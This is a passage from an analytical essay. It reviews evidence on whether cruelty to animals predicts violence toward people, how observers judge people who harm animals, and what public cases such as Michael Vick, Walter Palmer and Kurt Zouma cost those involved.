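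Findings about particular methods of cruelty are less certain. One analysis of the 180 inmates found that drowning animals and having sex with them both predicted later violence. A second analysis of the same men, using similar tests, found that drowning animals did not predict violence, but starting to abuse animals at a young age did. With so few men and so many methods to compare, some of these results are probably due to chance.

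Prison studies also show that an observer learns little from the absence of cruelty. Faunalytics' *Animal Abuse As A Sentinel For Human Violence* summarises a critique of this research in which Patterson-Kane and Piper (2009) found that most violent offenders report no animal abuse. In the first version of the illustrative town, learning that a man had never been cruel to animals would lower the chance that he was violent only from 5% to about 4%.

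### Starting from the cruelty

An observer usually learns first that someone has been cruel to animals, and then has to guess whether that person is violent toward people. Results are easier to apply to that guess when a study also starts with people known to have been cruel to animals.

In *Violence in Animal Cruelty Offenders*, the FBI's Behavioral Analysis Unit examined 259 cases of active cruelty, as opposed to neglect. The offenders were all male, with an average age of 34. About 73% had arrests for other crimes, and 60% had an arrest for violence against a person before, during or after the cruelty case. These men had all come to the attention of the police, and most people who hurt an animal never do, so the 60% figure may not apply to a neighbour who is only rumoured to have hurt one.

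A Massachusetts study did include a comparison group. According to *Recurrent Childhood Animal Cruelty*, Arluke and colleagues (1999) compared the criminal records of 153 animal abusers with those of 153 other people. The state's Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals (MSPCA) had prosecuted the abusers for cruelty between 1975 and 1996. According to the society's web page *About the Link*, the abusers were five times as likely to have committed violence against people, four times as likely to have committed property crimes and three times as likely to have committed drunken or disorderly offences. Animal People's *Animal /child abuse* (1997), an early press report on the research, put the share of abusers who had committed violent crimes at 38%. Together these figures imply that between 7% and 8% of the comparison group had done so.

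Arrest records from Chicago seem to contradict this. Faunalytics' *Animal Crime Demographics* summarises a study of every incident there between 2009 and 2012 in which a crime against an animal was the primary or secondary charge. The study counted 1,990 primary charges and 605 secondary ones. When offenders faced other charges, these were mostly for drugs or other nonviolent offences, and violent crime was the second least common type. The researchers attributed the animal crimes to gangs and segregated neighbourhoods, and rejected the idea that such crimes come from disturbed minds.

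The findings contradict each other mostly because the studies used different methods. The FBI unit and Arluke's team looked through people's criminal records, whereas the Chicago researchers looked only at what else happened in the same incident. A man with an old conviction for assault would not count as violent in the Chicago data if police later found him starving his dog. The Chicago charges also included neglect and the possession of certain dogs by felons, which people can commit without wanting to hurt an animal. Because the data recorded only the top two charges, a murderer who also stole a car and killed a dog would not appear at all.

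Defining cruelty is a problem throughout this research. *Intentional Cruelty vs Neglect* points out that several major studies, including the one by Arluke's team, count deliberate cruelty and neglect together. If only deliberate cruelty is associated with violence, including neglect will hide part of the link. Estimates of how many ordinary people have been cruel also vary enormously. In Kellert and Felthous's interviews, 72% of the noncriminals recalled at least one act, while about 3% of the children reported any in a long-running family study described in Pacific Standard's *Does Being Cruel to Animals as a Kid Predict Later Criminal Behavior?* The rate among ordinary people is the denominator of the likelihood ratio, so the diagnostic value of "cruelty" depends heavily on what the researcher, or the neighbour, means by the word.

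Arrest records also depend on where police look. The National Link Coalition's *Bibliography* lists a 2024 article in which Lynch and Genco report evidence of racial and income bias in the enforcement of animal protection rules. If officers mostly find cruelty in places where they are already making arrests, people arrested for cruelty will tend to have records for other offenses too, even if cruelty is just as common elsewhere.

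Surveys avoid this problem because they do not depend on the police. Longobardi and Badenes-Ribera describe a survey of 41,931 American adults by Vaughn and colleagues (2009), in which people who admitted hurting an animal on purpose were more likely to report many kinds of antisocial behaviour. The strongest association was with robbing or mugging someone. The link is probably real, since it appears in surveys as well as in criminal records and prison interviews. An observer therefore has good reason to be wary of someone who repeatedly hurts animals on purpose, though a single childhood act is much weaker evidence.

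### Whether cruelty leads to violence

The link has two main explanations. One, the graduation hypothesis, is that cruelty to animals comes first and leads specifically to violence against people. The cruelty might dull a person's sympathy, as Kant thought, or give them practice at violence. Kellert and Felthous listed improving aggressive skills among nine motives for cruelty, and Animal Wellness Action's *Animal Cruelty Human Violence Link Fact Sheet* (2023) suggests that people who take part in staged animal fights may become desensitised to suffering.

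The rival explanation, general deviance, treats cruelty to animals as one of many offences with common causes. It implies that cruelty could come before, after or alongside violence, and that people who are cruel to animals should also steal, take drugs and start fires more often than others. The Animal Legal Defense Fund's *Animal Cruelty's Link to Other Forms of Violence* (2024) states that most research supports general deviance, even though animal advocates have some reason to prefer the graduation hypothesis, which makes cruelty to animals look like a threat to public safety.

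Arluke's team checked which offence came first in the Massachusetts records and found that cruelty to animals was no more likely to precede violence than to follow it. According to the 1997 press report, however, the crimes against animals usually came first. The published analysis deserves more weight, but it does not settle the question for children. The people in the study were 31 years old on average, and children who torment animals seldom get a criminal record for it. Because the records cover only offences that reached the authorities, they provide little evidence of what these people did as children.

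Prison interviews do cover childhood, but researchers ask about cruelty in childhood and violence in adulthood, so the cruelty always comes first. An inmate who was hitting other children long before he hurt a cat would still seem to have graduated from animals to people. Longobardi and Badenes-Ribera conclude that the evidence supports both explanations, but their case for graduation depends mainly on such studies.

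Walters (2013) used two meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, to test whether animal cruelty is linked specifically to violence. The first combined 14 studies and found that violent offenders were more likely than nonviolent offenders to have a history of cruelty. The second used fewer studies and found that cruelty correlated as strongly with nonviolent offending as with violent offending, although results varied widely between studies.

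General deviance can explain both results, even though the first seems to favour graduation. Violent inmates may be more deviant than nonviolent inmates in every respect, with criminal careers that start earlier and last longer. They would then have more animal cruelty in their past even if cruelty had no special connection with violence. Graduation has more difficulty explaining the second result, because hurting animals is not practice for crimes such as forging cheques.

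The link seems to be stronger for serious offences. In a study of 3,648 Swiss pupils by Lucia and Killias (2011), cruelty to animals was more strongly associated with vandalism, violence and serious property crime than with shoplifting. Cruelty may therefore be a sign of serious misconduct in general, which matters to more observers than violence alone. A lender, for example, worries more about theft than about assault, and the abusers in Massachusetts were four times as likely as other people to have committed property crimes.

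The best evidence on causation comes from studies that measure cruelty first and offending later. Longobardi and Badenes-Ribera found several, and in these, too, cruelty predicted both aggressive and nonviolent offences. In a 2014 study of 1,336 delinquent youths, Walters found that cruelty predicted both kinds of offence even after accounting for age, sex, ethnicity and early behaviour problems. But when Walters and Noon (2015) studied essentially the same youths and accounted for temperament, they found no link between cruelty and later aggression. The cruel youths tended to be fearless and disinhibited, and these traits seemed to explain their later offences.

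A boy who isn't afraid of punishment and rarely stops to think may hurt a cat at ten and a stranger at twenty, without the first act leading to the second. In that case his cruelty to the cat reveals his character, as Kant said in his lectures, but does little to form it. Stopping him from hurting the cat would not prevent the later violence.

Violence at home is another likely cause of both cruelty to animals and violence against people. In Kellert and Felthous's interviews, aggressive criminals who had been cruel as children were especially likely to have had abusive or alcoholic fathers. One man, who used to beat mules as his grandfather did, said, "I beat on animals to get back for the beatings I got." In the family study that Pacific Standard reported, the children of violent parents were more likely to report cruelty to animals 14 years later, but the children of parents who had abused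 animals were not. The children therefore seem to have been reacting to violence between people rather than copying their parents' treatment of animals.

The same study found that people who had been cruel to animals as children were more likely to commit domestic violence as adults, as the graduation hypothesis predicts. They were also more likely to be its victims, which the hypothesis does not explain. A violent childhood could explain both. *Childhood exposure to interpersonal and animal-directed violence* (2026) noted that children who witness cruelty to animals often also suffer abuse or witness domestic violence.

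In some homes, cruelty to a pet is part of the violence against a person. A man may kick his wife's dog to frighten her, or threaten to kill it if she leaves. An observer who hears about the dog has then learned of abuse he is already committing against her. Such cases make cruelty to pets a better sign of violence against people, but only because somebody loves the pet. They give no reason to expect such violence from a man who is harsh with animals that nobody cares about.

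### Slaughterhouses and local crime

Cruel people differ from others in so many ways that it is hard to isolate the effect of the cruelty itself. Studying slaughterhouse workers partly avoids this problem. Most presumably take the job because they need work, so their choice reveals little about their characters. If they become more violent, the killing may have hardened them.

In *The Jungle*, Upton Sinclair suggested that men who crack the heads of animals all day get into the habit and practise on their friends and families. Fitzgerald, Kalof and Dietz (2009), in *Slaughterhouses and Increased Crime Rates*, tested this idea using data from 581 rural American counties from 1994 to 2002. They compared slaughterhouses with five other industries, including steel forging, truck-trailer manufacturing and industrial laundering. The work in these industries was also low-paid, repetitive and often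 dangerous, and many of them employed large numbers of immigrants, but their workers did not kill animals.

They compared each county with itself in other years, so permanent differences between counties could not produce the result. They also controlled for unemployment, poverty, migration and the number of young men. Indexes of arrests and reported crimes both rose with the number of slaughterhouse workers in a county. None of the five other industries had a significant effect on either index. Opening an average slaughterhouse, with 175 workers, would raise the arrest index by about 3%.

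The results for particular crimes are less consistent. Between 1994 and 1997, arrests for violent crime rose by 0.0221% for each additional worker. Fitzgerald and colleagues calculate that 4,000 workers would therefore bring an increase of nearly 1%, but this is an arithmetic error. Their own figures imply that 175 workers would raise violent arrests by about 4%, and 4,000 would more than double them. Over the whole period, the effect on violent arrests disappeared, while arrests for rape and other sex offences rose with slaughterhouse employment. Fitzgerald and colleagues suspect that a change in the official statistics in 1998, which added hundreds of tiny slaughtering businesses, diluted the later data. That may be right, but with 11 measures of crime and two periods, a few significant results could also appear by chance.

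A second study, *The Slaughterhouse, Social Disorganization, And Violent Crime In Rural Communities*, gives the idea some support. It found that counties with a slaughterhouse had higher rates of total arrests, arrests for rape and arrests for offences against the family than counties without one. Both studies linked slaughterhouses to rape, but Fitzgerald and colleagues found no significant increase in family offences between 1994 and 1997, although they had expected one.

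Neither study shows who committed the crimes. County crime figures can rise because slaughterhouse workers become violent or because other residents commit crimes against them. Fitzgerald and colleagues mention reports of cross burnings and physical confrontations in meatpacking towns, where many of the workers were immigrants. Police may also have watched the newcomers more closely. In the 1994–1997 analysis of individual crimes, arrests went up but reports of crime did not, as closer policing would produce. But the index of reported crimes did go up over the longer period, so policing is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

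Even if slaughterhouse work does make people violent, it may not do so by reducing their sympathy. Workers might still pity the animals, find killing them distressing, and take that distress out on others at home. To distinguish this from a loss of sympathy, researchers would have to measure how the same workers feel about animals and people before and after they take the job. The county studies are therefore weak evidence for Kant's causal claim. They also pose a problem for him, because any harm they show would come from slaughter, which he permitted.

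### Contempt for animals and contempt for people

Few people torture animals or assault strangers, but many place little value on animals. In *Prejudice Across Species Lines*, Jaeger (2024) asked whether people who value animals less also look down on other people. The first of his two studies used 2008 survey answers from 56,759 people in 46 European countries. They said how much they agreed that humans were meant to rule over nature, and picked from a list the groups they would not want as neighbours.

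People who did not want a neighbour of another race had 28% higher odds than other people of endorsing human rule over nature more strongly, or 22% higher after Jaeger allowed for age, sex, education, income, religion and politics. With so many respondents, even a small difference is statistically reliable, but an observer could infer very little about any individual from one this small. The question is also a rough measure of attitudes to animals, because someone could believe that humans are meant to rule over nature and conclude that they ought to rule it kindly.

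Jaeger's second study used more direct questions. Among 1,566 Dutch adults, those who were more prejudiced against immigrants thought better of factory-farmed meat, felt less shame about it and ate more of it. Eight of the 11 associations remained when Jaeger controlled for social and political differences, but all were modest. The largest correlations were about 0.22, which means prejudice accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in those answers. None of these measures involved cruelty, and most participants ate meat, which is an accepted harm.

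A likely common cause is social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups to rank above others. People who score high on it tend to be prejudiced against both animals and low-status groups. In several earlier studies that Jaeger cites, the link between the two prejudices disappeared once researchers accounted for this preference.

It therefore matters who the observer is. The first premise of the argument from reputation is that one disposition governs how an actor treats both the weak and its equals. Jaeger found that belief in human supremacy was associated with prejudice against marginalised groups, such as immigrants and racial minorities, but not significantly with prejudice against the other groups on the list, which included Christians, large families, heavy drinkers and political extremists. None of these other groups is exactly anyone's equal or superior, but the pattern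 still suggests that someone who looks down on animals is likely to look down on people he considers beneath him, and may treat those he considers his equals well. If so, an immigrant who saw his contempt for animals would learn more about how he was likely to treat them than a business partner would.

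## How observers judge people who are cruel to animals

A person's reputation depends on what observers believe about him, whether or not they are right. Few people who hear that a man has beaten his dog know about prison interviews or arrest records, but they may still think worse of him. The second premise of the argument from reputation is that observers infer something about an actor from how it treats the weak, and then deal with it differently. Psychologists have tested the inference by asking people to rate imaginary characters. Testing whether people then deal with someone differently is harder, because participants need something real to give or withhold.

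### Acts as evidence about a person

In January 2009, an American television programme named John Thain, the former head of the bank Merrill Lynch, the worst person in the world. He had spent $28,000 of the bank's money on office curtains while cutting thousands of jobs. His annual pay of $83.1 million had caused much less anger. *Moral signals, public outrage, and immaterial harms* (Tannenbaum, Uhlmann and Diermeier, 2011) explains such reactions with a person-centred account of moral judgement.

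On this account, people who hear of an act judge how acceptable it was, and also treat it as evidence of how good or bad the person who did it is. Tannenbaum and colleagues trace the idea to Hume, who suggested in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that people blame others for behaviour that indicates a bad character.

People have a practical reason to care about character, since it helps them predict who will cooperate and who will cheat. The curtains cost Merrill Lynch almost nothing, but observers can sensibly worry that a man who buys them in the middle of mass redundancies may also make bad decisions when more is at stake. In Bayesian terms, people respond to how strongly they think the act indicates a person's character.

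Psychologists have found that several things affect how much an act seems to reveal about a person's character, including how much he gives up to do it, how quickly he decides, how much control he has and whether other people do the same. When a man kicks a dog, the act seems revealing because nobody forces him to do it, most of his neighbours don't do it, and he gains nothing that would explain it.

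If the account is right, the damage to a person's reputation need not match the harm they caused. People could judge one act less wrong than another and still judge the person who did it worse, a pattern known as act-person dissociation. This pattern would be hard to explain if people judged character only by adding up the harm someone had caused.

### The man who beat his girlfriend's cat

Tannenbaum and colleagues asked 68 students to compare two men, John and Robert. Each man learns that his girlfriend has been unfaithful and flies into a rage. One beats up his girlfriend, and the other beats up his girlfriend's cat. The researchers varied which name went with which act.

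The students compared the two men on a scale from 1 (the man who beat his girlfriend was worse) to 7 (the man who beat the cat was worse), with 4 meaning no difference. They rated whose act was more immoral at 3.04 on average, so they thought beating the woman was worse. They also answered eight questions about character, such as which man was more sadistic, more likely to enjoy the suffering of others or more likely to help the homeless. The average for these questions was 4.47, so they thought the man who beat the cat was the worse person.

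That average is less than half a point from the middle of the scale. *Supplementary materials for “Moral Signals, Public Outrage, and Immaterial Harms”* reports that 52 of the 68 students (76%) were harsher on the cat-beater when judging character than when judging acts, though many of them thought the same man was worse on both counts or had no preference on one. Only 21 students, fewer than a third, clearly judged one man's act worse and the other man's character worse. All 21 thought that beating the woman was the worse act but that the man who beat the cat was the worse person. If such reversals were equally likely in either direction, the chance of all 21 going this way would be about one in two million.

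Comparing two men side by side may encourage people to look for a contrast between them. In a follow-up study, Tannenbaum and colleagues therefore divided 273 adults into four groups, each of which read about only one of the men and judged either his act or his character. They first read about a student cheating in an exam, a swindler who targeted the elderly and a drunk hit-and-run driver. These cases gave them a sense of the 0-to-100 scale and discouraged them from giving the man they read about the highest possible score.

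| What participants rated | Man who beat his girlfriend | Man who beat her cat | Size of the gap (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How bad the act was | 80.0 | 73.0 | 0.35 |
| How bad the man's character was | 51.0 | 61.4 | 0.50 |

The last column gives Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. A *d* of 0.50 is a moderate effect. The two sets of ratings would overlap a lot, and a randomly chosen rating of the cat-beater's character would be harsher than a randomly chosen rating of the other man's about 64% of the time.

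The questions about the act included how much punishment it deserved, so people seem to think that the man who beat his girlfriend deserves the heavier sentence but that the man who beat the cat is the crueller person. Reputation depends mostly on how observers judge the person rather than the act, because someone choosing a tenant or a business partner has to predict how that person will behave.

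But the questions about character were narrow. In the follow-up study, participants rated how sadistic and cruel the man was and how likely he was to have normal human feelings. Tannenbaum and colleagues think of moral character as including both empathy and integrity, and they chose the cat story to reveal a lack of empathy. Participants didn't rate whether the man would repay a loan or keep a promise, and someone who thought he was cruel might still have trusted him to do both.

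#### Whether rarity explains the result

Beating a cat might seem revealing just because few people do it. The students did think it was rarer than beating a girlfriend. When asked which was more common, they gave an average answer of 2.00, close to the "beating a girlfriend" end of the scale.

Tannenbaum and colleagues tested whether rarity explained the students' judgements by checking whether those who thought cat-beating especially rare also judged the cat-beater especially harshly. They found almost no relationship between rarity and judgements of character (a correlation of −0.05), and no reliable relationship between rarity and judgements of the acts (0.16). The difference between judgements of character and judgements of the acts also remained when they controlled for rarity.

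This is good evidence that rarity is not the whole explanation, but it could still play a part. Most students agreed that beating a cat was rarer, so their answers varied little, which made any effect of rarity hard to detect. The sample was also only 68 students, so the true correlation between perceived rarity and judgments of character could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.28 to 0.19.

An act's rarity is also a poor guide to how much observers can learn from it about a person, so they would be right not to condemn an act merely for being unusual. Few people collect beer mats, for example, but that is no reason to fear someone who does. How accurately observers judge people who are cruel to animals depends on the kind of cruelty, since the link with violence seems to be stronger for repeated and deliberate acts.

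#### The cat's owner and the cat's innocence

Tannenbaum and colleagues did not try to explain why people find cruelty to animals so revealing, and their story allows several explanations. The cat belongs to the man's girlfriend, so participants may have seen the beating as a way of hurting or frightening her. If so, they judged him harshly partly because a person loved the cat, and they might judge him much less harshly for beating a stray.

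The girlfriend has also betrayed the man, while the cat has done nothing to him. Her infidelity gives participants an explanation for his violence other than a taste for cruelty, though it does not excuse the beating. They have no such explanation when he attacks the cat. The study therefore changed both the victim's species and the victim's part in the quarrel.

Researchers could separate these explanations by testing a version of the scenario in which the man beats his girlfriend's little brother. If people judged him as harshly as the man who beat the cat, the victim's innocence or weakness would explain the result better than its species. The argument from reputation could still hold, because it concerns weak victims in general, and animals are only the most familiar example.

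### Disgust at the person, anger at the act

Roger Giner-Sorolla and Hanah Chapman used the same two stories to study emotion. Giner-Sorolla had found that people tend to feel disgust when somebody breaks a taboo and anger when somebody violates another person's rights. But Chapman and others had found that violations of rights sometimes cause more disgust than anger. The two suspected that disgust was a response to the wrongdoer's character.

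The Association for Psychological Science's *Bad People Are Disgusting, Bad Actions Are Angering* reports a study in which 87 American adults compared the man who beat his girlfriend with the man who beat her cat. Participants rated their disgust and anger using both words and photographs of facial expressions. As in the earlier studies, they tended to judge beating the cat as less immoral, but the man who did it as having the worse character. Participants who judged his character more harshly reported more disgust but not more anger.

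In two further studies, Giner-Sorolla and Chapman varied whether a character wanted to hurt someone and whether anyone was hurt. People reported more disgust than anger at a character who wanted to cause harm, even if he failed, and more anger than disgust at one who caused harm without meaning to. The researchers described the full results as complex and in need of more study.

The distinction matters for reputation because disgust and anger may lead to different responses. Disgust makes people keep away from rotting food and might make them keep away from a cruel man too, while anger makes them want to see him punished. If so, people who are cruel to animals would be especially likely to lose friends and partners. Giner-Sorolla and Chapman measured how participants felt but did not test whether they would avoid the man.

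Their results also suggest that an actor's motive affects his reputation more than the amount of harm he causes. But the experiments compared malice with accidents, so they do not show how observers judge someone who knows about the suffering and is indifferent to it, such as a farmer who crams hens into small cages.

### The cancer researcher and the pet groomer

The comparisons between beating a woman and beating her cat all used the same story about a jealous man. *The pipeline project* provides evidence from other stories and much larger samples. In it, Schweinsberg, Madan and colleagues (2016) had 25 research groups repeat ten unpublished studies by Uhlmann and his collaborators. Two of the ten examined how people judge someone who harms animals, and both results passed all five of the project's main replication tests.

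The original researchers chose laboratories where they expected the effects to appear, so the project is better evidence that the findings are reliable than that they hold everywhere. Schweinsberg and colleagues acknowledge that the laboratories may have hoped to confirm the results. To limit this bias, they published nearly all of the analysis plan in advance and kept every participant in the data.

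One study asked participants to compare two women who work with small animals, on a scale from 1 to 7, as in the study of John and Robert. The first woman works at a cancer research centre, where she exposes mice to radiation to give them tumours and then injects them with experimental drugs. The other works in an expensive pet shop, where she shampoos gerbils and ties bows on them.

In the *Online Supplements for the Pipeline Project*, about 3,000 people judged the cancer researcher's work to be much more praiseworthy and beneficial to society than the pet groomer's, by an average of 1.79 points from the middle of the scale (*d* = 1.43). But they judged the groomer to be more caring and kind-hearted, and the researcher to be more cold-hearted and aggressive, by an average of 0.45 points (*d* = 0.46). The preference for the groomer's character was almost as large outside the United States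 as within it.

Kant thought that a praiseworthy aim could justify a vivisectionist's cruelty. Most participants seem to have agreed that the aim justified the work, but they still thought slightly less of the woman who did it. A good reason for harming animals may therefore protect someone from blame, but not entirely from seeming cold.

But the comparison with the groomer may exaggerate the harm to the researcher's reputation. Someone who washes gerbils for a living may seem unusually gentle, so participants could have preferred her character without thinking badly of the researcher. A fairer comparison would be with a cancer researcher who used cells in a dish. Participants also did not say which woman they would hire, and an employer who needed a laboratory assistant might not mind one who seemed a little cold.

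### The animal rights activist who went hunting

In the other study, participants read about Bob Hill, who had just returned from his fourth big-game safari in five years, and saw a photograph of him with an antelope he had shot. Some read that he was president of an animal rights group called Furry Friends Forever, some that he led an association of big-game hunters, and the rest that he led the medical charity Doctors Without Borders. They then rated him from −5 (extremely blameworthy) to +5 (extremely praiseworthy) and rated how much they trusted him.

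| Bob Hill's job | Average moral rating in the replication |
|---|---|
| President of an animal rights group | −2.57 |
| President of a hunters' association | −1.77 |
| President of Doctors Without Borders | +0.58 |

People blamed the activist more than the head of the hunters' association, but the difference was fairly small (*d* = 0.33). The difference in trust was nearly three times as large (*d* = 0.96), with the activist scoring −2.87 for trustworthiness and the hunters' leader −0.67 on another scale from −5 to +5. The original study of 192 students had found the same pattern, although its evidence barely favoured a difference in blame over no difference. The replication, with about 3,700 participants, provides strong evidence for this pattern.

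Hill kills the same antelope in every version, so the harm to the animal cannot explain why people trusted the activist less. They seem to have objected to his hypocrisy in secretly doing what he campaigns against. Participants who approved of hunting rated the activist at −1.67 and the hunters' leader at −0.06, a gap twice as large as in the whole sample.

When Hill ran a medical charity, participants still rated him on the praiseworthy side of the scale after he killed the antelope. They either saw little wrong with the hunt or let his humanitarian work outweigh it. The study therefore supports the person-centred account more than the idea that harming animals damages a reputation.

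The result also suggests that actors can affect how much harming animals would damage their reputation. Someone who harms animals after publicly promising to protect them has broken his word, which other people care about whatever they think of animals. Actors who have never claimed to care about animals avoid this penalty, so they have less reason to hold back.

#### People who kick their dogs

Another of the ten studies was mainly about how much people resented company executives, but it also shows what people think of those who are cruel to their own animals. The researchers asked 158 students at Yale and Northwestern to assume that hell exists and to estimate what percentage of various groups would go there.

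On average, the students condemned 59% of people who kick their dog when they have had a bad day. They gave the same figure for drug dealers and lower figures for car thieves (50%), shoplifters (39%) and vandals (34%). The lowest figure was for social workers, at 17%. A half-serious question is a crude measure of opinion, and "people who kick their dogs" suggests a habit, which is more revealing of character than a single kick. But the dog belongs to the person who kicks it, so the students were not reacting to an attack on somebody else's pet.

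### People who rank animals far below humans

Most people who think little of animals never beat one, so observers are more likely to hear their opinions than to see them be cruel. *Speciesism, generalized prejudice and perceptions of prejudiced others* (Everett et al., 2019) reports three studies of how people react to someone high in speciesism, the tendency to give animals less moral weight because of their species. The studies compared these reactions with reactions to racists, sexists and homophobes.

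Participants thought worse of people high in speciesism than of people low in it. They also expected speciesists to be more prejudiced against groups of people and to score higher on social dominance orientation. They drew similar conclusions about people with more familiar prejudices. According to Faunalytics' *Prejudice And Speciesism Becoming More Recognizable*, participants also thought speciesists would make worse social partners in various roles.

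Participants took a person's attitude to animals as evidence of how that person would treat people, and the argument from reputation depends on this inference. The inference may be partly accurate, since Jaeger found a link between prejudice against people and low regard for animals. But the link was weak, so an observer who expects every speciesist to be a racist will often be wrong.

In the last of the three studies, Everett and colleagues tested behaviour as well as opinion. They used the dictator game, in which one person decides how much money to give to another, who has no say. Faunalytics reports that participants could give away some of their pay for the study, and that they gave less to people high in speciesism. Their low opinion therefore affected what they did with real money, which ratings alone cannot show.

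The game still differs from most of the dealings that make a reputation valuable, because a participant who shows disapproval by giving a speciesist less keeps more for himself. A shopkeeper who turns away a cruel customer loses a sale, and an employer who rejects a callous but talented applicant has to hire someone less able. People who give a speciesist less in the game may be much less willing to refuse to deal with one when they would lose by it.

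Participants also could not protect themselves by giving nothing to a speciesist, because the recipient had no chance to cheat or harm them. They probably gave less because they disliked the recipient or disapproved of his views, and some may have done so out of sympathy for animals. The argument from reputation holds only if observers avoid a cruel actor out of concern for themselves. Testing that would require participants to entrust money to someone who could then keep it.

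It is also unclear whether participants judged speciesists more harshly than they would have judged ordinary people. The researchers compared people high in speciesism with people low in it, and most people, who love some animals and eat others, probably fall somewhere in between. Participants may have been rewarding unusual concern for animals as much as penalising a lack of it.

### From a bad rating to a refusal to deal

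The studies of the jealous man have the same problem. Tannenbaum and colleagues compared one violent man with another and did not include a man who heard the news and hurt nobody. Their results show that beating a cat can make a man's character look worse than beating a woman does, but without a harmless man for comparison, they do not show how far either act would lower his standing.

People who rate imaginary characters also know almost nothing else about them. The neighbour of a real man who beats his cat may know that he is a reliable plumber, or that he looked after his dying mother, and each further fact makes any single act less important. Describing Bob Hill as the head of Doctors Without Borders instead of a hunters' association, for example, raised his moral rating by 2.35 points, almost three times as much as describing him as an animal rights activist lowered it.

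Refusing to deal with a real person often means giving something up, which condemning an imaginary man does not. Tannenbaum and colleagues came closer to measuring what people would give up, although their study was about hiring, not animals. They asked 81 adults to choose between two applicants for chief executive. One wanted $2 million a year, and the other $1 million a year plus a signing bonus worth $40,000.

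Participants preferred the cheaper applicant when his bonus was cash, but when it was a marble table, they preferred his rival, who cost nearly a million dollars more. Their preference for the rival was stronger if the table was to have the first applicant's portrait carved into it. They also thought that asking for the table revealed more about him than asking for a high salary did about his rival. This belief accounted for about a fifth of the effect on their overall opinion of the applicants, which included whom they would hire.

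So people may be willing to pay a great deal to avoid someone whose character they distrust. But the participants were spending an imaginary company's money, and the table suggested a fault that matters directly in an executive, who controls a large budget. Beating a cat is not as obviously relevant to the job, since an employer would first have to believe that a man who is cruel to animals will also treat staff or customers badly.

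People do not always make that prediction, even about someone they dislike. In the original version of another study that the pipeline project repeated, 46 people compared a chief executive who ignored only his Black employees with one who ignored everybody. They thought the bigot was the worse person and preferred the other man as a friend, a colleague or a daughter's boyfriend. But when asked which man was more likely to behave immorally in future, they gave an average answer of 3.96, almost exactly the middle of the scale.

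The study had so few participants that it could have missed a real difference in expectations. Still, the result suggests that people can shun someone without expecting him to behave worse. Tannenbaum and colleagues similarly doubt that people consciously work out what an act reveals, and think that such judgements are probably quick and intuitive. If so, a cruel person could lose friends even if his cruelty predicts nothing about his other conduct, because observers would be acting on their dislike of him.

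This makes the human response to cruelty more dependable in that observers don't have to work out how likely the cruel person is to harm them. But it is less dependable where observers don't feel disgust at cruelty, because they would have to be persuaded by evidence that the cruel person was also a danger to them.

These ratings cannot give a value for *L*, the actor's loss in the deterrence condition, because points on a cruelty scale cannot be converted into money or lost trade. An experiment could estimate the loss by asking participants to choose a partner for a paid task, where the more skilful candidate has been cruel to an animal. The researchers could then increase that candidate's advantage in skill until participants chose him.

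## What public cases cost the people involved

When a famous person harms an animal, the press often reports how employers, sponsors and voters respond. Such cases can show whether people who condemn someone also stop dealing with them, which ratings of imaginary characters cannot show.

| Actor | What they did | How it became known | Legal penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Vick, American football player | Paid for a dogfighting ring and helped to kill dogs | Police search of his property, 2007 | 23-month prison sentence |
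| Walter Palmer, dentist | Shot Cecil, a well-known lion in Zimbabwe, with a bow | Press reports, 2015 | None |
| Kurt Zouma, footballer | Kicked and slapped his cat | Video that his brother posted online, 2022 | 180 hours of community service and a five-year ban on keeping cats |
| Kristi Noem, politician | Shot her hunting dog about 20 years earlier | Her own memoir, 2024 | None |

### Michael Vick

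In 2007 Michael Vick was the star quarterback of the Atlanta Falcons, on a ten-year, $130 million contract. That April, police investigating his cousin over drugs searched a house Vick owned in Virginia and found dozens of pit bulls. Vick at first denied any part in dogfighting. In August he pleaded guilty to a federal charge, admitting that he had provided most of the money for the dogfighting and had helped kill six to eight dogs, by methods including drowning and hanging.

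The National Football League (NFL) suspended Michael Vick indefinitely, Nike ended his sponsorship, and he filed for bankruptcy in 2008. His bad reputation caused only part of this. He could not play football in prison, so he would have missed two seasons even if every team had forgiven him. The league also objected to the gambling on the dogfights.

How teams treated Michael Vick once he was free is better evidence of what his reputation cost him. His sentence ended on July 20, 2009, the league conditionally reinstated him a week later, and the Philadelphia Eagles signed him by mid-August. They agreed to pay him $1.6 million for the first year, compared with an average of $13 million a year under his old contract. Some of that drop must reflect doubts about whether he could still play after two years away.

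Michael Vick rebuilt his football career after his dogfighting conviction. The Associated Press named him the NFL's comeback player of the year for 2010, and in 2011 Nike sponsored him again and the Eagles gave him a six-year contract worth up to $100 million. On paper, he was earning more per year than before his arrest.

Many members of the public stayed angry for much longer. When the NFL made Vick an honorary captain for its all-star game in January 2020, hundreds of thousands of people signed petitions against the choice, but the league kept him.

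Vick is now head coach at Norfolk State, a university in Virginia. Florio (2026), in *Mike Vick, Norfolk State lose after his order was ignored*, introduced him as one of a growing number of former NFL players who coach college teams. The university kept him for nearly two seasons without a conference win. His team won its first conference game under him in November 2026, as Davis (2026) reported in *Norfolk State caps off campaign with Vick's first career MEAC coaching victory*.

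### Walter Palmer

Walter Palmer, a dentist who practised near Minneapolis, reportedly paid about $50,000 to hunt a lion in Zimbabwe. The lion, Cecil, was popular with tourists and wore a tracking collar for Oxford University researchers. Palmer wounded him with an arrow in early July 2015 and killed him hours later.

After newspapers named Palmer on July 28, protesters gathered outside his practice and vandals attacked his holiday home in Florida. People who had never been his patients filled review websites with abuse. He closed the practice. It reopened without him in mid-August, and he went back to work on September 8. In October, Zimbabwe's government announced that his papers had been in order and that it would not charge him.

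Palmer missed several weeks of work, mostly because of protests and threats. The abusive reviews don't show how many patients he lost, because the people who wrote them weren't his patients.

He said he had believed the hunt was legal and would not have shot the lion if he had known it had a name or was part of a study. His regret was about which lion he had killed, and according to press reports, he was hunting again by 2019, in Mongolia. If other hunters drew the same lesson, the outrage would have protected only famous lions.

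### Kurt Zouma

Zouma, a French defender, was playing for the London club West Ham United when a newspaper published the video in February 2022. He apologised. West Ham fined him two weeks' wages, reportedly £250,000, and gave the money to animal charities. Adidas ended its sponsorship of him, and animal welfare officers took his cats away.

West Ham still picked Zouma for its match the following evening, and spectators booed him whenever he touched the ball. His manager, David Moyes, explained that Zouma was one of the team's better players. Zouma pleaded guilty in May and was sentenced in June. In 2023 West Ham made him club captain. The club released him in 2025, when he was 30 and had struggled with injuries. He signed for CFR Cluj in Romania.

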